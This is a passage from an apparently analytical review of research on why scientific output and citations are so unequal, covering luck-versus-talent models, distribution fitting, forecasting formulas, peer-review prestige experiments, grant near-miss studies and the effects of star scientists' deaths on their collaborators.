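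In this model, luck means only what changes from one paper to the next. Q includes anything that helps with every paper someone writes, which can include a good supervisor, a rich department or a fashionable subfield. Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics would be the same if Q reflected such factors, and none of their checks explained why Q differs between people. Their sample also did not include anyone who left physics early. Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019), in *Success and luck in creative careers*, found that hits also occur at random points in literary and musical careers, and that a model with Q again fits better than one without it.

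Daniel and Todd report that Liu and colleagues (2018) later found "hot streaks", in which a scientist's best papers come close together. If so, Q is only approximately constant over a career, though the biggest hit still falls at random because a streak can begin at any point.

Simkin challenged the need for a talent factor. He simulated 1,000 scientists with 25 papers each and no differences in ability. The chance that others copied a citation was proportional to the logarithm of the cited author's total citations, and a tenth of citations were self-citations. In more than half the runs, at least one scientist had three or more of the 25 most-cited papers. The chance of this would be 0.2% if citations had nothing to do with the author. The simulation also roughly reproduced the observed distributions of Q and luck. Simkin also argued that Sinatra and colleagues miscalculated the curve for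 their no-talent model. His corrected curve is much closer to the Q model's, though the Q model still fits better.

Simkin's simulation shows that reputation alone could produce something that looks like Q, but not that it does. The simulated scientists publish all their papers at the start, so the simulation can't test whether Q is stable over a career. In the real careers, papers published after a physicist's biggest hit did about as well as those published before it. If a hit drew much more attention to a physicist's other work, the later papers should have done better, although papers from the few years before the hit would have benefited too. Experiments that vary a scientist's reputation test the effect of reputation more directly.

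Prizes are a partial check on whether Q measures anything besides popularity. Sinatra and colleagues found that Q ranked Nobel laureates above other physicists more accurately than total citations or paper count did. Simkin (2020), in *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality*, calculated from their data that the correlation between Q and winning the prize is only 0.19. But the correlation would be low in any case because so few physicists win. If one in a hundred had won, even a perfect ranking would give a correlation of about 0.27 with the logarithm of Q, or 0.44 with Q itself. So 0.19 is weak evidence that Q and merit are unrelated.

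According to Simkin's figures for mathematics, only six of 22 winners of the Abel Prize, one of the field's highest honours, are on a list of the 100,000 most-cited scientists. Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's last theorem, is not on it. But fewer than 1% of mathematicians are on the list, so the prize-winners are about 29 times as likely to be there as their colleagues. Citations evidently reflect merit to some extent, though most of the best people are not among the most cited.

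### A world ruled by chance

*Talent vs Luck* (2018), a simulation by Pluchino, Biondo and Rapisarda, gives chance a much larger role. Its 1,000 simulated people have talents on a bell curve with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and all start with the same capital. Over 40 years they run into lucky and unlucky events at random. An unlucky event halves a person's capital, and a lucky one doubles it with a probability equal to the person's talent. Capital ends up extremely unequal, and the richest people usually have near-average talent and very good luck.

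The model's rules largely guarantee this outcome. If lucky and unlucky events are equally common, a person one standard deviation above average in talent gains an extra 0.05 doublings of capital per event, which makes them about 40% richer after ten events. Chance alone gives equally talented people a spread of 2.8 doublings over those ten events, a factor of nearly seven. Talent therefore accounts for about 3% of the variance in the logarithm of capital after ten events and 12% after forty. Since far more people have average talent than exceptional talent, the luckiest person usually has roughly average talent.

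The simulation shows that extreme inequality is compatible with small differences in talent. It can't be used to estimate how much scientists differ in talent, because it assumes the size of those differences. It also assumes that talented people meet no more opportunities than others and have no protection against bad luck. Both assumptions are doubtful in research, where people choose their problems and can abandon the ones that aren't working.

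### Why the shape does not identify the cause

Some researchers have hoped to infer the cause of unequal output from the exact shape of its distribution. Management researchers first disagreed about whether performance follows a bell curve. O'Boyle and Aguinis argued in 2012 that it often follows a power law instead. Beck, Beatty and Sackett replied in 2014 that many large departures from the bell curve are artefacts of how people measure performance.

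Daniel and Todd were not convinced by the statistics on either side. Beck and colleagues' software often failed to fit a power law, so they compared the bell curve only with an exponential distribution, which is not heavy-tailed. That comparison was a poor test of O'Boyle and Aguinis's claim. The disagreement is also partly about definitions, because a psychologist who defines performance as behaviour and one who defines it as results can both be right about the same workers.

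Aguinis himself later helped overturn the power-law claim. Joo, Aguinis and Bradley (2017), in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, compared how well seven distributions fit 229 samples, covering about 625,000 people in occupations from film directing to grocery checkout. Distributions with exponential tails, including power laws with an exponential cutoff, fit best in 75% of the samples. Smolinsky's refit of Lotka's data on chemists also has an exponential tail.

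Joo and colleagues attribute an exponential tail to some people steadily adding output faster than others, and a lognormal tail to feedback in which past output increases future output. Zhukov and colleagues, who studied fighter pilots, grant winners and Olympic athletes, interpret the same shapes in nearly the opposite way. In their scheme, a geometric tail indicates that chance dominates, and a lognormal indicates that skill has had a fair opportunity to accumulate. They take only a power law as a sign of runaway advantage.

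At least three processes lead to a geometric distribution. The first is cumulative advantage among equals who started together, as in Simon's model. In the second, each person publishes at a steady rate, and these rates follow an exponential distribution across the population. In the third, everyone is equally productive and has the same chance of quitting after every paper. Talent could matter a great deal in the second case and not at all in the others, but a histogram of papers per person would look the same in all three.

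Zhukov and colleagues found that a lognormal fitted the upper tail best in all five of their main data sets, which covered 1,148 German pilots of the Second World War, 1,323 computer scientists and 524 biologists with American research grants, 446 American swimmers and 137 French fencers. They also split the records into 17 smaller cohorts and periods, 13 of which had enough people to test. A lognormal fitted best in nine of these, a power law in three and a geometric distribution in one. The power-law cases included pilots who entered combat in 1940, when highly trained Germans faced less prepared opponents, and American swimmers in the period of Michael Phelps. The geometric case was biologists whose first grant came between 1996 and 2000, around the time the National Institutes of Health doubled its budget.

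These explanations are plausible, but Zhukov and colleagues found them after seeing which periods stood out. For the biologists, a lognormal also fitted acceptably. The method itself tends to favour the lognormal, because they compared the three curves on the largest part of each data set where a lognormal was adequate. They had no record of how many missions a pilot flew or how many proposals a scientist submitted, so a scientist with 20 grants may be unusually good at winning them or may just have applied more often.

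To separate the causes of the inequality, researchers need to follow the same people over time or observe the effects of an outside change. The random timing of hits within a career and predictions made early in a career are therefore more informative than any histogram.

### From hindsight to forecast

Daniel and Todd give a simple rule for how unequal forecasts will be when output is heavy-tailed. Suppose output is X × Y, where a recruiter can measure X beforehand, and Y is unknown and independent of X. A candidate's expected output is then X times the average of Y. Since that average is the same for everyone, forecasts are exactly as unequal as X. For example, if X is intelligence on a bell curve and Y is heavy-tailed luck, output is heavy-tailed and intelligence predicts it, but the forecasts follow a bell curve.

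For lognormal output, the rule leads to a formula. Let r be the fraction of the variance in log output that a recruiter can foresee. The forecasts are then lognormal with a spread of σ√r, and the top-share formula becomes

share of the group picked in advance = Φ(σ√r − z),

with z = 2.33 for the top 1%, as before. Take σ = 1.5. In hindsight, the top 1% produce Φ(1.5 − 2.33), or about 20% of all output. If a third of the variance is foreseeable, σ√r is 0.87, and the 1% with the best forecasts produce Φ(0.87 − 2.33), or about 7%. Other values of r give the following shares, all with σ = 1.5:

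| Variance foreseeable | Correlation of forecast with log output | Share of the 1% picked in advance | Share of the 10% picked in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.20 | 2% | 16% |
| 10% | 0.32 | 3% | 21% |
| 25% | 0.50 | 6% | 30% |
| 33% | 0.58 | 7% | 34% |
| 50% | 0.71 | 10% | 41% |
| 100% (hindsight) | 1.00 | 20% | 59% |

A forecast that picks out 1% of people who go on to produce 7% of the output is valuable, because that group produces seven times as much as an average group of its size. But with a third of the variance foreseeable, the 1% picked beforehand would include only about one in six of the people who end up in the top 1%.

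The value of r for research is much less certain than the formula. General mental ability is the most studied predictor of job performance, and Daniel and Todd cite estimates of the correlation that range from 0.22 to 0.65. The corresponding values of r are 5% and 42%. Much of the disagreement is about how to correct for unreliable measurements and for employers having already screened the workers in the samples. Two meta-analyses of broadly the same data arrived at 0.51 and 0.22 because they made different corrections. Conscientiousness correlates with job performance at about 0.2. Most of this evidence is from ordinary jobs, where output varies far less than in research.

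Tests of young people with exceptional mathematical ability are more relevant. Daniel and Todd describe a study by Agarwal and Gaulé of contestants in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students. Each additional point, out of 42, was associated with 2.6% more publications and 4.5% more citations later. Gold medallists were about a hundred times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, as people with doctorates from top-ten programmes. The association between scores and later output was almost as strong among contestants who had taken doctorates at the same university, so admission to the best departments doesn't fully explain it.

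Even so, most of the variation remains unexplained. These scores stop at 42 points, so a perfect score predicts only six to seven times as many citations as a zero, although Daniel and Todd call the forecasts lognormal. If contestants' scores have a standard deviation of ten points and their later citations have σ = 1.5, the score accounts for about 9% of the variance, and the top 1% by forecast would get about 3% of the citations. The Fields Medal figure is compatible with this, because a modest shift in a distribution can greatly change the odds at its far end.

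A researcher's early papers are probably a better guide. By a rough calculation from the variances that Sinatra and colleagues estimated for their physicists, Q estimated from three papers would predict about 22% of the variance in log career citations. Five papers would raise this to 30%, and 20 papers to 46%. Prediction is limited because an estimate of Q from a few papers partly reflects luck, and because Q does little to predict how many papers someone will go on to write. The physicists' total citations have a σ of only about 0.9, so the top 1% picked after five papers would get about 3% of later citations, and those picked after 20 papers about 4%, compared with 7% for the top 1% picked in hindsight.

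These values are optimistic for a recruiter. Every paper has to be ten years old before its citations count, so a forecast from someone's first six years is only available in year 16. The calculation also assumes that the Q model is right, and the real forecasts were worse than the model implies. Sinatra and colleagues used scientists' first 20 papers to predict their h-index (the largest number h such that h papers have at least h citations each) at 40 papers. The actual h-index was within two standard deviations of the prediction for 71% of scientists, but the figure would be about 95% if the model captured everything. The h-index is also easier to predict than the quality of future work, because old papers keep collecting citations.

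Reputation could also inflate these values. In Simkin's simulation, reputation alone would make early citations predict later ones. The r could therefore be much higher for the credit people receive than for what they contribute.

Daniel and Todd nevertheless guess that large foreseeable differences are common in complex work. They reason that recruiters can measure many of the factors that multiply together to produce output. If output were the product of 100 equally variable factors and a recruiter could measure 50 of them, r would be 50%. They admit that the guess rests more on general impressions than on the studies they reviewed. The olympiad scores and the calculation for physicists suggest a lower r at the start of a career, perhaps 10% to 30%, and a higher one once there is a substantial body of work to judge.

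Daniel and Todd cite a result by Denrell and Liu that when forecasts are much less reliable for some candidates than for others, the most impressive forecasts come disproportionately from the unreliable group, because a very high score in that group is more likely to be an error. A recruiter should therefore discount a spectacular reference from an unknown source more than a good score on a dependable test.

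Excessive caution also lowers expected output. With σ = 1.5, average output is about three times the median because a few people produce far more than the rest. A selection process that avoided every odd candidate and reliably chose people of median output would do worse, on average, than choosing at random.

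## Experiments on how reputation adds to success

Simkin's simulation showed that reputation alone could make equally able scientists look very unequal. To measure how much reputation contributes in practice, researchers need cases where recognition changes while the work stays the same. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1968 that eminent scientists get more credit than unknown ones for comparable work, and called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew. Others have since tested the idea by hiding popularity counts or authors' names, and by tracking scientists who won a grant or an honour and similar scientists who did not.

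### Songs with and without download counts

The clearest evidence that popularity leads to more popularity comes from an experiment with music. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and let them listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. A fifth of them saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how many earlier visitors in their own "world" had downloaded each song. The eight worlds, each with about 700 people, all started with no downloads, so the experiment in effect ran eight times from the same starting point.

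In the first of two experiments, every visitor saw the songs in a random order. In the second, the worlds that showed download counts listed the most downloaded songs first.

In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently, and the inequality was greater in the second experiment. *Predictability in an unpredictable artificial cultural market*, a 2009 reanalysis, reports that the top song in one world had 81 of 834 downloads, while one song had none and another had three. An equal split would have given each song about 17.

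Success also became harder to predict. Salganik and colleagues measured the average difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds, and compared it with the difference between random halves of the independent group. The difference between worlds was larger, especially in the second experiment. Since the songs and the mix of visitors were the same everywhere, even someone who knew everything about a song could not have predicted exactly how well it would do.

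Better songs, meaning those more popular among people who chose independently, still did better on average. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any outcome was possible for the rest.

*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, tested whether false popularity could become real. Participants saw the true ranking inverted, with the least popular songs shown as the most popular. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the market as a whole did not settle into the inverted order. According to *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021), which reviews these experiments, the inversion weakened the link between a song's appeal and its success and reduced total downloads.

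Some of the effect probably comes from people choosing what they notice first rather than deferring to others' taste. The same review describes an experiment by Hogg and Lerman in which an item's position in the list mattered twice as much as information about other people's choices. One laboratory experiment found no effect of social influence. The best songs can also still win when success is unequal. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) argues from a model that if a site ranks songs by quality, social influence predictably turns the best ones into blockbusters.

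Scientists have more reason than teenagers to judge for themselves, because building on a bad paper can waste months. But Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, which have critics and advertising. The experiment also left out the effect of reputation, which is important in science because a well-known scientist's next paper starts with an advantage. None of the bands had a reputation that could help its next song.

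### One manuscript under different names

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, measured that advantage with a finance paper by two of the team. Vernon Smith is a Nobel laureate with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. A journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper, and 534 sent reports. The cleanest comparison uses the 313 reviewers whose invitations named no author. They learned of an author, if at all, only when they opened the manuscript, so the name could not affect who agreed to review. Their recommendations were:

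| Author shown on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Inoua | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name also rated the same conclusions as better supported by the evidence. The reports were anonymous, so reviewers had little to gain from flattering him. Huber and colleagues think it more likely that they assumed a famous economist's paper was good. That assumption may be reasonable, but it makes Smith's publications a less reliable way to judge him, because his earlier reputation helped get them published.

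Many journals name the author in the invitation, which changes who agrees to review. Of the researchers who replied, 39% accepted when the invitation named Smith, 29% when it named Inoua and 31% when it named nobody. Reviewers who accepted knowing that Inoua was the author were also milder, and his disadvantage compared with anonymous review was no longer statistically significant, while Smith's advantage remained.

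The experiment used a single paper at a single journal, an extreme contrast in fame, and reviewers who knew they were taking part in a study. But an earlier experiment by Okike and colleagues had a similar result, Henry reports in *Study: Peer Reviewers Swayed by Prestige*. Reviewers for an orthopaedics journal were more likely to recommend a manuscript with distinguished authors' names on it than an anonymous one.

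The prestige of a university or country seems to matter less than personal fame. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* reports an experiment in which 4,147 scientists from six disciplines rated abstracts with varying affiliations, and it found only weak evidence of bias. Rating an abstract has lower stakes than reviewing a paper, but an analysis of real submissions to leading science journals, publicised by the University of Vermont, also found only slight advantages in acceptance for top-ranked universities and larger teams. Those advantages could partly reflect better papers.

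Language models can show the same bias. *Prestige over Merit* (2025) had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, review identical papers under randomly assigned names and affiliations. The model was significantly more likely to reject papers attributed to less prestigious institutions. Newer models may behave differently, but replacing human reviewers with a model does not automatically remove the advantage of a prestigious affiliation.

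Hiding authors' names from reviewers is the obvious remedy for prestige bias, but its benefits are uncertain. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* covers 21,535 articles at 71 computer science conferences and found that newcomers to a conference had a smaller share of the papers where reviewers could see names, though those conferences may differ in other ways. Fox and colleagues ran a large randomised trial and concluded that anonymity substantially reduces prestige bias, but a detailed critique on the blog Absolutely Maybe expressed less confidence in the evidence and uncertainty about the size of the effect.

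Reviewers who saw Smith's name were 2.2 times as likely not to recommend rejection as those who saw Inoua's, but a favourable review adds a limited number of citations because authors can send a rejected paper to another journal. Judging by the duplicate papers that Larivière and Gingras studied, even if a name always got a paper into the better of two journals, it would only about double the paper's citations.

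### Grants narrowly won and narrowly missed

Grants can add to success in a more lasting way, because they bring money and time as well as recognition. In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) studied a Dutch programme that gives recent PhDs up to about €250,000. The funder ranks applicants by review score and awards grants in that order until the money runs out. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff have almost the same scores, so which of them gets a grant is close to random.

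Of the applicants who narrowly won, 26% later won a mid-career grant from the same funder, compared with 10% of those who narrowly missed. After eight years, the winners had received more than twice as much from later grants as the others, a difference of about €180,000. By 2018, 28% of the winners were full professors, compared with 19% of the others.

Part of the gap arose because people who missed the first grant often did not try again. Only 40% of them applied for a mid-career grant, compared with 59% of the winners. Among applicants, 25% of those who had missed the first grant succeeded, compared with 44% of those who had won it. If the winners had applied only as often as the others but still succeeded 44% of the time, about 18% of them would have won a mid-career grant instead of 26%. The winners' higher application rate therefore accounts for roughly half of the gap.

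The Dutch effect may be unusually large. Across 14 programmes run by six funders in Canada and Europe, 20% of applicants just above the funding line later won another grant from the same funder, compared with 18% of those just below. This comparison is less reliable because those funders do not follow scores strictly. As in the Netherlands, earlier winners were more likely to apply again, but there was no consistent evidence that reviewers gave them higher scores.

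Bol and colleagues found that applicants just above the funding line did not go on to have detectably more publications, more citations or a higher h-index than those just below it. This is the most important Dutch result for the citation skew. The grant improved people's careers without visibly increasing their scientific output. The study could have missed a small increase, but one would expect a different result if early success quickly led to more and more citations.

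*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) found the opposite pattern in the United States. It studied junior scientists who applied to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1990 and 2005 for its standard research grant, worth $1.3 million over five years on average. It compared 561 applicants just above the funding line with 623 just below it. Beforehand, the two groups did not differ significantly on any of the ten measures, including earlier publications and citations.

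Narrowly missing an NIH grant raised an applicant's chance of permanently disappearing from the NIH system by 12.6 percentage points, according to a regression estimate. But the near-miss applicants who stayed did better work, by the usual measures, than the winners who stayed. In the first five years, 16.1% of the near-miss group's papers were among the top 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. Both groups published about the same number of papers.

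Selection may explain the gap. If rejection drives out weaker scientists, those who remain will look better on average even if rejection taught them nothing. Comparing people close to the funding line makes the groups similar at the start, but not necessarily after some have left. Wang and colleagues tried to correct for this by removing winners until the same fraction of each group remained. They removed winners who had published many papers but few highly cited ones, which raised the winners' average as much as possible. The gap shrank but did not disappear.

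This correction works only if everyone who stayed after a rejection would also have stayed after a grant. Suppose 100 winners and 100 rejected applicants are equally good. Twenty winners stay for reasons unrelated to ability, while only the ten best rejected applicants stay. Removing the ten weakest of those 20 winners leaves ten people who are mostly from the better half of the 100 winners. They still look worse than the ten rejected applicants who stayed, even though rejection made nobody better.

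Wang and colleagues found that the people who remained in the two groups had similar records before the decision, which suggests that selection was modest. The 14 Canadian and European programmes, however, point towards selection. Rejected applicants who reapplied there also had more citations per paper than winners who reapplied, but the difference vanished when the comparison included everyone near the funding cutoff, including those who didn't reapply. Rejection probably does little to improve people's work, and narrowly winning a grant does little to raise their citations.

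### Citations after a prestigious appointment

A narrower question is whether fame adds citations to existing work. In *Matthew*, a 2012 working paper that became a journal article in 2014, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang studied biomedical scientists who became investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large research foundation. The appointment is a major honour, but it also brings a large budget, which could improve later work, so they counted citations only to papers the scientists had published before their appointment.

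They matched each of these papers to one by a scientist who had won an early-career prize but not the Hughes appointment. The two papers in each pair had appeared in the same journal and year, had similar numbers of authors and had been cited at nearly the same rate up to the year before the appointment. These criteria were so strict that they found matches for only about half of the papers, which gave 3,636 pairs.

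Across all pairs, the appointment had a small effect. Papers that were at least two years old gained little or nothing. Papers from the year just before the appointment gained about 24 extra citations over the next ten years, compared with an average of 68 for the matched papers. That gain moves an average paper from the 72nd to the 81st percentile.

The gain was larger where readers had less other information for judging a paper. Recent papers in less prestigious journals gained about 2.6 citations a year, twice as many as those in more prestigious ones. Papers on newer topics also gained more. Scientists who were already well cited gained only 0.3 citations a year, while the others gained 2.9.

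Even the figure of 24 may be too high an estimate of the effect of fame. New papers have hardly any citation history to match on, and the selection committee may have recognised good ones before other scientists started citing them. Azoulay and colleagues ruled out that the gain came mainly from the elite scientists who typically serve on such committees, but they could not rule out that the committee was good at spotting papers that would do well.

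Looser comparisons overstate the effect more clearly. When Azoulay and colleagues compared papers written after the appointment and matched scientists only on their past record, the appointees' papers had 12% more citations. Requiring the papers to be in the same journal removed more than a third of that advantage. They also describe a better natural experiment, in which Simcoe and Waguespack studied proposals for internet standards. Announcements of these proposals sometimes replaced authors' names with "et al." more or less at random. Proposals got fewer downloads when this hid a prominent author than when it hid an obscure one. Here too, the conventional method exaggerated the effect of status.

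### Reputation against the full spread

The gain from a Hughes appointment is small compared with the differences between papers. Ten years after the appointment date, the matched papers by other prize-winners averaged 56 citations, with a standard deviation of 73. If citations are lognormal, σ is about 1. The 24 extra citations on recent papers are an increase of 35%, or 0.3 on the log scale. If only half of all papers got this increase, it would account for only about 2% of the variance in log citations.

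Reputation could matter more for career totals if it rises with ability. In Nielsen and Andersen's data for 2015, σ is roughly 1.5. If each standard deviation of ability brought 35% more citations for the same work, which is a generous assumption, a scientist at the 99th percentile would get twice as many citations as the median scientist for an identical paper. Without this advantage, σ would be 1.2, and the top 1% would have about 13% of citations instead of about 20%. If reputation varied just as much but was unrelated to ability, removing it would lower the top 1%'s share by less than one percentage point.

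So reputation might explain about a third of the top group's share under a generous assumption, and much less under others. The rest includes luck, long careers, large laboratories and differences between fields, as well as merit.

These estimates could still be too low, because most of the studies compare people who were already established, and becoming known may matter more than any later honour. Under the logarithmic rule in Simkin's simulation, Smith would get about three times as many copied citations as Inoua for the same paper. Smith's actual citation total is about 1,300 times Inoua's, mostly because Smith has had a much longer career and produced more work.

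Small advantages could also compound over decades, as a known scientist attracts better students and more money. Azoulay and colleagues deliberately excluded this compounding. The grant studies include it, and they found large effects on funding and jobs but no clear gain in citations.

The Hughes appointment helped most where the quality of a paper was hard to judge, so reputation probably counts for more in a field without agreed standards. In AI safety, a well-known name may therefore be a less reliable sign of good work than in biomedicine.

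## Deaths of star scientists and their collaborators' output

Economists call a researcher's influence on other people's work a spillover, and publication and citation counts miss much of it. Spillovers are hard to measure because scientists choose whom they work with. Productive scientists tend to work with each other, so a star scientist's coauthors would probably publish a lot even if the star did nothing for them. Looking at what happens when a collaboration begins or ends doesn't help much either, because people may start working together when their careers are already improving and stop when one of them is losing interest in research.

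An unexpected death ends a collaboration for reasons unrelated to the survivors' prospects. If the survivors' output then falls compared with that of similar scientists, the loss of the collaborator is probably the cause. The fall understates what the star contributed over a lifetime, because survivors keep the techniques they learned from the star before the death. The fall by itself also doesn't show whether it came from losing the star's ideas, money or contacts.

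### The 112 sudden deaths

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) applied this reasoning to American life scientists. It began with an elite pool of 10,349 people, about 5% of the profession, who met at least one of seven criteria. Four criteria are based on a whole career: exceptional NIH funding, exceptional citations, exceptional patenting, and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. The other three can be met earlier: a Hughes appointment, an early-career prize, or an NIH award that extends the grants of outstanding researchers. The pool therefore ranges from Nobel laureates to promising scientists in their first independent post.

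Of these scientists, 248 died between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. Azoulay and coauthors used obituaries to set aside 136 whose colleagues could have foreseen their deaths, mostly from cancer. The other 112 died suddenly, most often of heart attacks, but also in plane crashes, diving accidents and murders. On average they were 57 years old and had published 140 papers.

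The study drew its coauthors from a roster of faculty at American medical schools, which yielded 5,267 people, or an average of 47 per star. The median coauthor had written only one paper with the star, and on average their last joint paper had appeared nine years before the star died. Because the roster lists only faculty, the study measures effects on peers, not on the star's current students and postdocs. About 8% of the coauthors had once trained with the star but had since become faculty themselves.

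Azoulay and colleagues then looked for a control for each coauthor, a similar scientist who had worked with an elite scientist who did not die. They sorted everyone into 51,200 cells by career stage, recent and total output, the number and recency of joint papers, and the star's citations. They drew each control at random from the coauthor's cell and found one for 5,064 coauthors, or 96%.

The comparison between the two groups is a difference-in-differences. For example, if coauthors' average output rises from 20 to 21 after the star dies, while their controls' output rises from 20 to 23, the estimated effect of the death is a loss of 2. The controls' increase of 3 is an estimate of how much the coauthors' output would have risen anyway, through ageing and the growth of science. A before-and-after comparison of the coauthors alone would miss this loss. The estimate is valid only if the two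 groups' output would have followed parallel trends had the star lived, and the trends were parallel up to the year of death.

As their measure of output, Azoulay and colleagues counted each scientist's papers per year and weighted each paper by its journal's impact factor, the average number of citations that the journal's articles receive. Their model has the form

expected output = exp(β × after + age effect + year effect + pair effect),

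where "after" is 1 in the years following the star's death and 0 otherwise. The pair effect gives every coauthor a separate baseline, so the model compares people with their own earlier record. The estimate of β was −0.086, and since e^(−0.086) is 0.918, output fell by 8.2%. For papers written without the star, the fall was 5.3%. These two results are the source of the "5 to 8%" by which the study is usually known.

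Both estimates are uncertain, with standard errors that imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 4% to 13% for all papers and 1% to 10% for papers written without the star. To check the method, Azoulay and colleagues gave the controls invented dates of death and found no effect, as expected if the method is sound.

The decline in collaborators' output was gradual. It became statistically clear only three or four years after the death, and there was no sign of recovery even 15 years later. Grief would probably have caused a sharp early fall that then faded. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that the star's last ideas took some years to run out, and that coauthors felt the absence most when they next had to apply for a grant.

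Output of the very best papers seems to have fallen most. Azoulay and colleagues had citation data on individual papers for the 2,852 coauthors and controls who were themselves in the elite pool. Among these coauthors, the number of papers in the most-cited 1% fell by about 15%, compared with 6% to 9% for more ordinary papers.

Among 6,515 coauthors of the 136 stars whose deaths colleagues could have expected, output fell less than after unexpected deaths, and the estimate was less certain. Output written without the star hardly changed. Coauthors' output may also have begun to fall before the death. Azoulay and colleagues infer that coauthors, and perhaps the stars themselves, adjusted in advance. If so, a group that has time to prepare for a departure can avoid part of the loss.

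### How the estimate changed between drafts

The published figure of 5 to 8% is the last of three estimates. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2007) reported a much larger effect in the first draft of *Superstar Extinction*, which they marked as preliminary. In December 2008, Azoulay and colleagues circulated a second draft that covered more stars and reported a smaller effect. The July 2009 revision kept only the sudden deaths.

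| Draft | Elite pool | Stars who died | Coauthors per star | Fall in coauthors' output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2007 | 7,276 | 137 | 73 | 8–18% |
| December 2008 | 8,963 | 161 | 51 | 5–10% |
| July 2009 | 10,349 | 112 | 47 | 5–8% |

The estimate may have shrunk because the larger elite pool brought in less eminent stars. The number of coauthors per star also fell, which suggests that name matching became stricter. Leaving out foreseeable deaths does not explain the smaller estimate, because those deaths already had weaker effects in the first two drafts, which included them. The matched controls do not explain it either, because the final estimates are almost the same without them.

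Some of the more detailed findings changed considerably between drafts. In the 2007 draft, former trainees lost about as much output as other coauthors. In the 2008 draft they lost twice as much, which Azoulay and colleagues took as evidence that trainees had more invested in the star's area of expertise. In the final version, trainees' estimated loss was about 3%, against about 8% for other coauthors, though the difference was not significant. All three versions found a lasting fall in output for coauthors in general, which is a good reason to trust that result more than any comparison between kinds of coauthor.

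### Ideas or connections

Those comparisons are nevertheless the main evidence on why output fell. The survivors may have produced less because they lost the star's work on joint projects. In that case, the star's most frequent coauthors should have lost the most output. But coauthors with only one or two joint papers lost about 7% of their output, and those with ten or more lost about 10%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The closest collaborators also seem to have found replacements, because their output without the star rose by about 6%, though this estimate is imprecise.

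Azoulay and colleagues thought it unlikely that the survivors' output fell because they had lost the benefit of a famous name on their papers. Their main reason was that output also fell for papers that the star had not co-authored. A famous name can help in peer review, as reviewers were much kinder to a manuscript when they saw Vernon Smith's name on it.

Patronage is harder to rule out. A star can help coauthors win grants or introduce them to other powerful people. Azoulay and colleagues tested whether losses were larger where the star had sat on an NIH review panel or had coauthors who had, where the star had been a central link between other elite scientists, or where the coauthor was a former trainee. None of the differences was significant.

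However, these tests could easily have missed a real effect. Only about five of the 112 stars had sat on a review panel in the five years before they died. The confidence interval for that comparison includes an extra loss of 8%, as large as the main effect. For the stars who were central links, the interval includes an extra loss of 11%. Azoulay and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not test for influence over journal editors. They found no sign that patronage explains the fall, but their data don't rule out that it explains part of it.

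There is somewhat better evidence that coauthors benefited from the star's ideas. Azoulay and colleagues measured how similar two scientists' topics were by the overlap between the subject keywords on their papers, excluding papers they wrote together. The model's coefficients imply that the quarter of coauthors closest to the star in topic lost about 17% of their output after the star's death, against 6.5% for everyone else. The 12.2% fall given in the published text appears to be only the additional loss for the closest quarter. Working at the same institution as the star made no clear difference.

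The coauthors' losses also depended more on the star's citations than on the star's funding. Output fell 11% for coauthors of stars in the top quarter of the elite pool by citations, and about 3% for coauthors of the other stars, which is not clearly different from zero. Coauthors of the best-funded stars did not lose significantly more than others. This pattern would be expected if the survivors had lost the benefit of the star's ideas, but the difference by citations has a p-value of about 0.08, and the difference by topic is at the conventional threshold of 0.05.

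Coauthors whose papers with the star always listed both of them in the middle showed no loss of output. In the life sciences, the middle positions usually go to the people who contributed least, so these pairs may hardly have known each other. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that a coauthor needed some personal tie to benefit from the star's ideas.

Other contacts seem to have protected the surviving coauthors. Those who had worked with no other elite scientist lost 15% of their output, while those who held the highest honours themselves lost almost nothing. The loss was also largest for younger coauthors and disappeared among those more than 25 years past their final degree. Later studies, including Khanna's *Aftermath of a tragedy* (2021) and Mohnen (2022), also use deaths to examine how the loss varies with position in the collaboration network or with the kind of star. Si and Wang (2026)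 cite both in *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity* when arguing that established researchers have varied networks and therefore depend less on any one source of expertise.

Si and Wang tested the role of similar expertise more closely. They looked for life scientists whose output fell within two years from more than 20 papers a year to fewer than three, and checked obituaries and personnel records to find out why. They found 63 who had died unexpectedly between 1995 and 2008, which gave 9,263 pairs of star and coauthor. For each pair, they calculated a distance from 0 to 1 by comparing the citations made by the journals in which each scientist had published.

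In their model, a coauthor at distance d from the star loses

a(1 − d)^α + b·d^β,

where α and β are both greater than 1. The first term stands for knowledge that only someone with similar expertise can absorb, so it is largest for close pairs. The second stands for skills that the coauthor lacks and cannot easily replace, so it is largest for distant pairs. Si and Wang assumed that high-quality work depends almost entirely on the first term, and that the sheer number of papers depends on both. The loss of quality should therefore shrink steadily with distance, while the loss of quantity should be large at both ends and small in the middle.

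The results roughly followed this pattern:

| Change relative to coauthors at middle distance | Close coauthors | Distant coauthors |
|---|---|---|
| Papers weighted by journal impact | −18% | no clear difference |
| Papers in the most-cited 15% | −11% | no clear difference |
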